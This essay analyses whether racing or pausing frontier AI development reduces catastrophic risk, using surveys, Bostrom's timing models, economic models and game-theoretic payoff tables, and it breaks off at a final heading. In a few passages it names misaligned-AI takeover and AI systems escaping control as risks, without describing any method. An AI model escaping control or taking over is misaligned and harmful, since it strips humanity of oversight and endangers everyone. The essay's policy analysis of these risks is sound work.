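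Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. This is the closest thing to survey evidence on the risk difference. In 2023, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. So researchers who saw a serious chance of disaster were divided on whether slowing down would reduce it. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though some may have had other reasons, such as concern about jobs.

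### How racing could raise the risk

The simplest way racing adds to the risk is by leaving less time for safety research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine that racing makes AI develop twice as fast. Stronger models would then replace each generation in half the time, so researchers would have half as long to study that generation and use it for safety work. By the time AI reached any given level of capability, they would have learned less about keeping it safe. Companies in a race also have a reason to move staff and computing power from safety to capabilities.

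Gan's model assumes that a year of safety research lowers the hazard rate, the monthly chance of disaster if none has happened yet, by 64% at every later level of capability. Gan chose that value to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that careful regulation would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%, so the figure is a more precise version of one group's opinion. The nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

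Racing also makes it harder to stop when something goes wrong. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risks, and capability restraint, which is the ability to slow or stop development when safety requires it. Evaluations are little use without restraint. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous enough to kill everyone, and a test would detect four out of five such models. A developer that can abandon a model after a bad result reduces the risk to 2%. A developer that has to continue because a rival is close behind still faces the full 10%.

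Many people at AI companies doubt that their companies could stop. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, which do not yet exist.

Racing also encourages secrecy. A company that fears imitation will hide its research, and a government will classify it, so outsiders cannot check whether a system is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think secrecy matters most for dangers that need a political response as well as a technical one. They list five catastrophic risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of shocks that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment removes only the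 first. Legislatures and diplomats need time to deal with the others, and better models cannot speed up their work very much.

If the risks are independent, even small increases add up. For example, if racing raises each of three risks from 2% to 4%, the chance that at least one happens rises from about 6% to almost 12%.

A race could lead to war even if no country directly tries to stop the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI might find the submarines and missile launchers that a country relies on for nuclear retaliation. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would keep them ready to fire at short notice, and automated advice could leave its leaders less time to recognize a false alarm. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people. A war could do that and still leave most of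 humanity alive, so this danger adds more to the general case against racing than to the argument from extinction.

They also concede that most of these dangers exist even if only the rival races, so one country's decision changes the total risk less than a comparison between a two-sided race and a treaty would suggest. They answer that the decision also affects whether the rival races, which is plausible but depends on how the rival thinks.

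### How restraint could fail or backfire

Some advocates of racing argue that safety research depends on the most advanced models. Methods that work on a weaker system may fail on a smarter one, and more capable models can do alignment research themselves. If researchers could learn about safety only from the most advanced models, a pause would delay the danger and the solution equally, and the difference in risk between racing and pausing could be close to zero.

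Carlsmith accepts that automated alignment research would help a great deal, but replies that the AI systems doing the research would need time too. A slower pace gives them more months of work at each level of capability before anyone builds the next. This answers the objection well for pacing, but less well for an indefinite halt, because after a while researchers may have learned most of what they can from existing models.

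A pause can also prolong exposure to dangerous systems. Gan separates the hazard of training a stronger model from the hazard of continuing to use an existing one. A pause removes only the first hazard, while the second continues every month until safety research reduces it. Stopping just before the most dangerous step is therefore safer than stopping at a level where people are already struggling to keep control.

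Many governments worry more that a less careful developer would take the lead. In Gan's model, a rule that limits the monthly risk a leading country may take lowers that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one if its rival is racing. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when the systems are most powerful and the rival can catch up. But the rival gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops. The rival starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up.

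These results concern a country that holds back alone. An agreement has a different weakness, which is that inspectors can't easily detect new ideas for improving algorithms, though they can count chips. Carlsmith warns that as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement's control becomes more dangerous. He also fears that an agreement could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

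Finally, a pause could make later progress more abrupt. If companies keep buying chips while they stop training stronger models, they accumulate unused computing capacity, called an "overhang". In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold during a two-year pause. Research speeds up less than computing power does, but a laboratory that resumed with its old priorities could still advance four times as fast as before. The extra safety knowledge gained during the pause would have to be enough to keep people safe through a much faster transition.

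Negotiators could prevent this by limiting chip production or by requiring a gradual restart. They could also let safety researchers use the growing supply of computing power during the pause. But each measure gives inspectors more to check. A treaty that only stopped training would be easier to agree on but more likely to backfire.

Carlsmith concludes that there is a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning creating the ability to slow or stop AI development, even though using that ability could go wrong. He says that people who admit humanity might need to slow down to survive, but oppose creating any means of doing so, have decided that in such a case "our plan is to die". His argument supports preparing to stop more firmly than it supports stopping now. A government that doubts racing adds enough risk to justify stopping today can still pay for ways to inspect data centres, in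 case later evidence points to a greater risk.

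## What waiting costs the people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. An aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them and slow or reverse ageing, so some people argue that delaying it would also cause deaths. Even people who want to slow down take this argument seriously. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure.

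Suppose superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favorable to racing. A one-year delay would then mean 62 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, it would be expected to save more of those people than died during it. A two-year delay would have to lower the chance by about 1.6 points. The strict claim fails this test because it doesn't account for the size of the reduction, but the moderate claim can pass it if safety research makes reasonable progress.

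### How Bostrom reaches 97%

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed because so many future lives are at stake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how the choice looks if only existing people count, and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds and infinite values. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die without treatment.

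Let A be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and B the number they would have with it. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × B. Launching is better than never launching if

(1 − x) × B > A

which means that x must be less than 1 − A/B.

Bostrom puts people's average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. For life expectancy with superintelligence, he assumes that rejuvenation would give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk of extinction is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

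The break-even risk is high almost entirely because of the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. It would fall much less if radical life extension were possible but unlikely. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of no change, life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77%.

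Bostrom told a reader that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure means only that launching would raise average life expectancy under these assumptions. It also comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. A heart patient with a 50% chance of surviving surgery today might have a 95% chance next year with a better surgeon. Even if surgery today is better than never having it, the patient may do better to wait.

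### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes the option to delay launching superintelligence. Everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before the launch and a 1-in-1,400 chance in each year after a successful one. Safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining extinction risk every year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more expected years of life than are lost to ordinary deaths during that year.

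His equations reduce to a simple rule. Let m be the yearly death rate before the launch, n the rate after it, and k the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the extinction risk has fallen to

(m − n) / (k + m)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. A world that starts with a 20% risk should therefore wait about eight months. The table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

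| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

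The waits are longest when safety research makes slow but useful progress. If it makes almost none, people die during the wait and the risk barely falls, whereas very fast progress soon removes most of the danger.

If the initial risk of extinction is 20% and research halves it every year, launching superintelligence now gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, compared with 40 if it is never launched. Waiting 2.6 years before launching gives about 1,270 years, because the risk falls to 3.4% and only about 6% of people die in the meantime. So even someone who cares only about people now alive, and who expects superintelligence to let them live for centuries, should prefer a short delay if it cuts the risk quickly.

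Bostrom then adds refinements, some of which lengthen the optimal wait and some of which shorten it. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, there is no wait. If people also value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, the wait is 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is still 17.9%. If research instead halves the risk every year, the risk at launch is about 4%.

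The model greatly overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are decades away from the age at which death becomes likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate of about 0.8% in the same formula changes the recommended wait from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. The correct wait would be a little shorter, because death rates will rise as people now alive grow older. But Bostrom's claim that the best delays are usually modest depends heavily on the 1-in-40 assumption.

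### Hurrying first and pausing later

Like some advocates of racing, Bostrom thinks safety research will go faster once developers have the most advanced system to work on. He expects a burst of progress when AGI arrives, followed by slower gains as researchers use up the easier ideas.

Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for a strategy of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate jumps to 70% for about four months and then drops to 25% for a year. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months after reaching AGI. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. At either level of risk, a planner who could also shorten the first five years would do so, to reach the period of fastest risk reduction sooner.

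This gives some support to racing, but only for developers who can pause at the end. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently a few months ahead, so it would probably lose its lead if it paused for 1.3 years. A race that brought AGI sooner but made the final pause impossible would remove the safest part of his plan.

In another version of the model, the length of the pause depends on repeated tests of the system. Developers launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. The modeled tests are too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so better ones might help more.

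Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would justify waiting much longer. If we expected ordinary medicine to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year delay as would now die during a delay of less than ten years. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because narrower AI systems that help biologists might provide many of the benefits that are supposed to justify the risk.

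### How much risk growth is worth

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones describes AI as potentially more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks when a society should accept the danger for the sake of growth. In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

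The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A second meal a day matters far more to a hungry person than a tenth car does to someone who has nine. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life six times as much as a year's consumption. Suppose also that if a planner stops the AI, consumption stays at the level it has reached. The planner should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% growth divided by 1% risk is ten. The table shows when that happens under different assumptions.

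| Benefit of each doubling of consumption | Best time to stop | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half the last doubling | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter of the last doubling | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

In the first row, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the other two, they soon have most of what money can give them and have more to lose by dying. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would not start the AI in any row, because 10% growth divided by 2% risk is five, which is less than the six years' consumption that a year of life is already worth.

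Longer lives change the result much more than greater wealth does, because extra consumption eventually adds little to a person's life, while an extra year adds a full year of everything the person values. In the second row, even unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth. A planner offered that wealth immediately in exchange for a single gamble would accept at most a 14% chance of extinction. If the AI also doubled everyone's remaining years, the limit would rise to 57%. Jones likewise finds that the tolerable risk is much greater if AI reduces mortality.

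This weakens the economic case for racing and strengthens the medical one. A government that wants superintelligence mainly for growth should tolerate a risk of a few per cent at most, unless it thinks people will value their fifth doubling of income as much as their first. Jones's planner also has no way to make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds safety progress during a pause, as well as growth that doesn't come from AI. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that pausing first is best in some cases.

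### Future people and consent

Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter. He told readers that this view might be part of a more plausible one, and that philosophers often work out a position's implications without endorsing it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Bostrom often drops this qualification in the paper and writes as if his conclusions held generally. Habryka added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on the slimmest chance of immortality.

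Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people now alive than on future generations. Another participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. But as Habryka pointed out, caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. Even slight concern for them changes the answer a great deal. One reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. At a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

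People alive now also want things besides more years of life. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned wanting one's children to be happy and wanting the world not to end. He objected that Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision. That is true, but a heart patient can refuse the operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. A company that launches a superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone exposes billions of people to a gamble they never agreed to and that many of them would refuse.

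Waiting doesn't have everybody's consent either. A woman dying of cancer might gladly accept a 20% risk for the chance of a cure, and a treaty would take that chance away. One participant in the discussion called a delayed cure a forgone benefit, not a harm. Another replied that someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint certainly harms the patient. The reply has some force against a government that forbids research, but most people would also stop a surgeon whose operation might kill everybody in the city. Even if no option has unanimous consent, most people would live through a delay and could then reconsider, which would be impossible after extinction.

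People also differ in how much they lose by waiting. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so that person gives up no chance of survival by waiting another year. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with an average of eight years left should want to launch as soon as the risk falls below 54%. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch.

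That argument assumes they would receive the treatments. One reader imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would live to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. This is an extreme case, and medicines usually get cheaper. But the poor have less reason to accept the gamble if they share the risk equally and may wait decades for the benefits.

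Averages can hide an even greater unfairness. One reader compared two deals. In the first, a government gives 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. In the second, there is a 3% chance that everybody gets those years and a 97% chance that everybody dies. The deals are equally good by Bostrom's simplest calculation, but the reader thought the first monstrous and the second worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. Both are good reasons to distinguish the deals, but also reasons not to decide by average life expectancy alone.

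### Whether a pause would become permanent

So far, the case for waiting has assumed that the wait would end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that it probably wouldn't. On this account, AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge, self-reinforcing flow of investment. A pause would break the momentum, frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. Restarting would be so hard that now may be the best chance humanity will ever have to build superintelligence, and wolajacy considers never building it worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

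Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Leaders may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He worries less about a leading developer pausing alone, because that pause ends once a competitor catches up. Under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, nobody could catch up, so there would be no such pressure to end it.

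Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, thinks people greatly exaggerate this danger. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares those who do to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out, in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also thinks it presumptuous to assume that today's society must act now because later ones can't be trusted to.

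Even wolajacy's account points to a long delay more than a permanent one, because chips would keep improving without the investment boom. If the price of computing power halved every three years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million after 30 years, and many more organizations could afford to restart. Thirty years is short in the history of a species, but at Bostrom's death rate, more than half of the people alive today would die in that time. Grace's claim that humanity would eventually build superintelligence is therefore compatible with wolajacy's claim that most of today's adults would miss it.

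The chance that a pause never ends matters more when the pause achieves little. In the example where research halves a 20% risk every year, a 2.6-year pause raises life expectancy from 1,120 to about 1,270 years. The pause is still worthwhile if the chance that it never ends, leaving people with their ordinary 40 years, is below about 12%. With an initial risk of 50%, that limit is about 45%. But if research removes only 10% of a 20% risk each year, the best pause in Bostrom's model adds less than one year of life expectancy, and even a one in 1,000 chance that it never ends would outweigh that gain.

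A government using Bostrom's model would not postpone launching superintelligence forever if research progressed as expected. The model sets a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that level. One reader feared that the government could repeat the calculation every year and always decide to wait a little longer, but this would happen only if research stalled or the government kept lowering the risk it would accept.

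Negotiators can likewise tie a pause to a condition. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Security experts could test whether a laboratory had met that condition. A pause that lasted until developers had proved a superintelligence safe would be much harder to end, because nobody yet knows what such a proof would look like.

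## Race or pause as a single choice between two rivals

So far, we have considered one government's choice and treated its rival's behaviour as fixed. But the rival is choosing too, and each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists study such choices with payoff tables, which show how good each combination of choices is for each player. In the simplest games, two players each choose once, without knowing what the other has chosen.

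People who think a treaty is hopeless usually have in mind what is in effect a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence seemed "extremely unstable", because both sides would be tempted to break out and afraid that the other would do so first. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to a 2025 call for a ban, warning in a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

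### Building nuclear weapons and using them

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, uses a nuclear arms race to explain the game. Building the weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, but if only one country has them, it can take 2 from its rival. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
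|---|---|---|
| Build | 1 | −1 |
| Do not build | 0 | −2 |

Building is better for each country whether its rival refrains (1 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −2). So both countries build and get −1, although both would have got 0 if neither had built. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

Using the weapons is a different game. Suppose each country can retaliate after an attack, but striking first destroys some of the other's missiles. If neither strikes, both get 0. A country that strikes alone suffers retaliation and gets −2, while its victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Each country therefore does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do.

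This is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect, and both players prefer the first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would break an AI treaty even if it were certain that its rival would keep it, whereas in a stag hunt, a government that trusts its rival to comply has no reason to cheat.

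### The risk at which cheating stops paying

To find out which game the AI race resembles, let W be the value of winning with a superintelligence that stays under control, D the size of the loss from extinction, and q the probability that the winner loses control and everyone dies. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that both sides are equally likely to win, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence.

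| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | (1 − q) × W − q × D | −q × D |
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q) × W − q × D |

If both race, each side's chance of winning balances its chance of losing, which leaves only the risk of extinction.

Suppose the rival pauses. Pausing as well gives 0, so it is better than racing if q × D is greater than (1 − q) × W. Rearranged, the condition is

q > 1 / (1 + D/W)

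The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover point and a stag hunt above it, where mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium. The crossover is 10% if extinction is 9 times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and one in a million if it is 999,999 times as bad. The crossover approaches zero as D grows, but reaches zero only if the loss is infinite.

This is the earlier break-even condition for a single government, with the residual risk set to zero. Any residual risk would raise the crossover and keep it at or above that risk, no matter how bad extinction was.

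The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear superintelligence think that building it is the same act as firing it. A country that has not built superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with, so Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a crossover above 50% only if winning would be better than extinction would be bad. One reader pointed out that this might be true for somebody who hopes to fill the reachable universe with whatever they value, but added that actual decision-makers do not reason that way.

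The crossover from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. A government deciding whether to betray a rival that has paused is choosing between no race and a race it would run alone, and it cannot lose in either case.

If losing is less bad than winning is good, perhaps because the rivals share many values, both sides may prefer a race to a pause when the risk is low. Suppose losing is half as bad as winning is good, and extinction is 9 times as bad as winning is good. Both sides then prefer to race, and neither wants a treaty, if the risk is below about 2.7%.

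The post argues that cooperation is possible given how seriously the heads of AI companies take the danger. Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, which is high enough if they think extinction is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that the probability is "not zero". If he meant 0.5% and thought extinction 99 times as bad as winning is good, he would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

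### Racing against a racer

If the rival is certain to race, the size of the loss D no longer matters. Racing then gives −q × D and pausing gives −q × D − (1 − q) × W, so racing is better by (1 − q) × W, which is positive for every risk below 100%. Even at a 99% risk of extinction, a country in this model would do better to race, because pausing would not make it any safer.

This result is central to the model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which two countries decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose that deployment costs 1, that the first country to deploy gets the whole benefit, and that deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would be a loss of 100 for each country. If AGI is worth 5, deploying it has an expected value of −6.5, so neither country should want to. But a country that waits while its rival deploys gets −10, because it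 bears the same risk without the benefit, so both hurry to deploy first.

Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from an AGI value of 1.1 to 12.2. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the top of the range rises to 112. Here, a worse catastrophe turns more of the races the countries would run anyway into bad bets, without making either country keener to race.

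Tan's model assumes that the rival will deploy if the country waits, so it describes a race that is already under way. It doesn't show that two countries would reject a pause if each expected the other to keep to it.

Both models also assume that joining the race leaves the risk unchanged. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* justifies this by assuming that only the winner's system matters, since the first superintelligence could stop all later ones. If joining instead raises the probability of extinction by j, pausing is the better reply to a racer whenever

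j × D > (1 − q) × W

Suppose extinction is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and there is a 10% risk of it if the rival races alone. A country should then stay out if joining would raise that risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. Joining might well add that much, by leaving both sides less time for safety research or by adding a second system that could escape control. If the loss from extinction were unlimited, the country should stay out if joining raised the risk by any amount, and race if joining lowered it.

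### How much trust a pause needs

Governments are seldom certain what a rival will do. Let b be the probability that the rival pauses. In the post's model, pausing is better than racing if

b > ((1 − q) × W) / (q × D)

If extinction is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the risk at 2% should pause when it thinks the rival is at least 49% likely to do the same. At a risk of 10%, it needs to think the rival is only 9% likely to pause. A greater loss from extinction makes cooperation easier by lowering both the risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt and the trust the players then need.

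Fear of defeat, by contrast, raises the trust a government needs before it will agree to a treaty. If losing the race were 10 times as bad as winning is good, the government that puts the risk at 2% would need 84% confidence in its rival instead of 49%. So people who dread a Chinese victory can accept that the race is a stag hunt and still have reason to refuse a treaty, because they do not trust China enough.

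### When racing buys only a little speed

In the post's model, a country that races alone gets the entire prize, so even a tiny risk has to be weighed against the whole prize. But a laboratory that skips some safety tests may gain only a few weeks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows for such smaller gains. In its model, each country chooses a normal or an accelerated programme, one country is certain to reach AGI first, and both suffer a shared loss if either accelerates.

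Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2. If both countries choose the normal programme, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 6. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning to 70%, its expected payoff is 7.6 minus the shared cost, so a cost above 1.6 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. If accelerating alone raises the chance only to 51%, a cost above 0.08 is enough. The shared cost again does not affect the choice of a country whose rival is already accelerating, because one accelerating country is enough to cause all of it.

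Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow fastest by cooperating. It finds that adding risks that accumulate over time, including misalignment, could make cooperation possible.

Roussel and colleagues link the speed a country gains directly to the risk it takes. Each country either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A country that pauses can still win, so pausing in this model resembles pacing more than a permanent ban. If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

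1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is about 2.718, Δ is the size of its lead, and σ measures the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence and whether anyone can. Equal rivals each have a 50% chance, and a lead counts for less when the uncertainty is high.

If a country that races wins, its system causes a catastrophe with probability r, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15%. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies the country's odds of winning by e^(r/σ). A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes all). C can be greater than 1, whereas in an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and others, the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed the benefit of winning.

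In a winner-takes-all race between two equal rivals, with σ at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of a safe win if both pause. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82%. Allowing for the 15% risk, it has a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing therefore raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, and is worse than pausing if C is more than 19.5 divided by 12.3, or about 1.6.

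If the rival is certain to race, pausing lowers a country's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%, because the country may still win, and its own system would be safe. Pausing is then the better reply if C is above about 8.9. In the post's model, by contrast, a country that paused against a racer had no chance of winning and so could not reduce the risk.

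For equal rivals, the general conditions are as follows, with A standing for the winner's advantage. Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if

C > A × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) / (2r) − 1

and pausing is better even against a racer if

C > A × (1 − r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) / (2r) − 1

If the rivals are unequal, each side replaces the factor of one half with the other side's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

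Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds", three of which can arise for the equal rivals above, depending on C. If C is below 1.6, the world is Preemption, in which mutual racing is the only equilibrium. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, it is Trust, a stag hunt. If C is above 8.9, it is Safe Harmony, in which both sides pause whatever they expect the other to do.

The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when there is a clear frontrunner. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. If C is above about 1.4, it prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it will do so unless C is above about 3.6. If C is 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. An American government that feared extinction and felt sure of its lead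 could be in the frontrunner's position.

### When a very small risk is decisive

The table shows what happens in this model as the risk from racing shrinks towards zero. The two middle columns are calculated from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, again for equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1. The last column shows how large the harm from extinction must be, as a multiple of the benefit from winning, for mutual pausing to be an equilibrium in the post's model.

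| Risk from racing | Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if C is above | Pausing is better even against a racer if C is above | Factor needed in the post's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 19 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 4.2 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 3.98 | 4.02 | 999 |
| One in a million | 4.00 | 4.00 | 999,999 |

In the post's model, the required factor grows without limit as the risk shrinks. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, both thresholds approach 4. (The two scales start from different baselines, but converting one to the other only turns the 4 into a 9.)

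The speed a country gains by racing shrinks along with the risk it accepts. Accepting a one-in-a-million risk raises its chance of winning by only about 2.5 in a million. Of that increase, 0.5 in a million is offset by the chance that a win ends in catastrophe, so the chance of a safe win rises by 2 in a million. Racing is therefore worse if a catastrophe is more than four times as bad as a safe win is good, and almost everyone would say that extinction is.

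So even when the possible loss is finite, a tiny risk can settle the choice if the advantage gained by taking it is equally tiny. A government may face that kind of choice when it decides whether to skip one more week of tests. Deciding whether to build superintelligence at all is closer to the post's model, because the whole prize is at stake.

The limit of 4 also depends on how much speed a rival gains by accepting a given risk. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same risk yields less speed and both thresholds approach 1.5. If σ is 0.01, they approach 49. Nobody has measured σ, and the assumption that speed always rises in proportion to the cut in safety is also a guess.

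Roussel and colleagues think that competition still dominates, but that a pause may be closer to serving each country's interests than people assume. Their evidence is that governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But people may be worried because they think extinction is likely, and its likelihood affects the model's results very differently from its cost. Raising the risk from 5% to 15% lowers the threshold for sustaining a mutual pause from 2.9 to 1.6, but raises the threshold for pausing while the rival races from 5.2 to 8.9.

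### The Manhattan Trap

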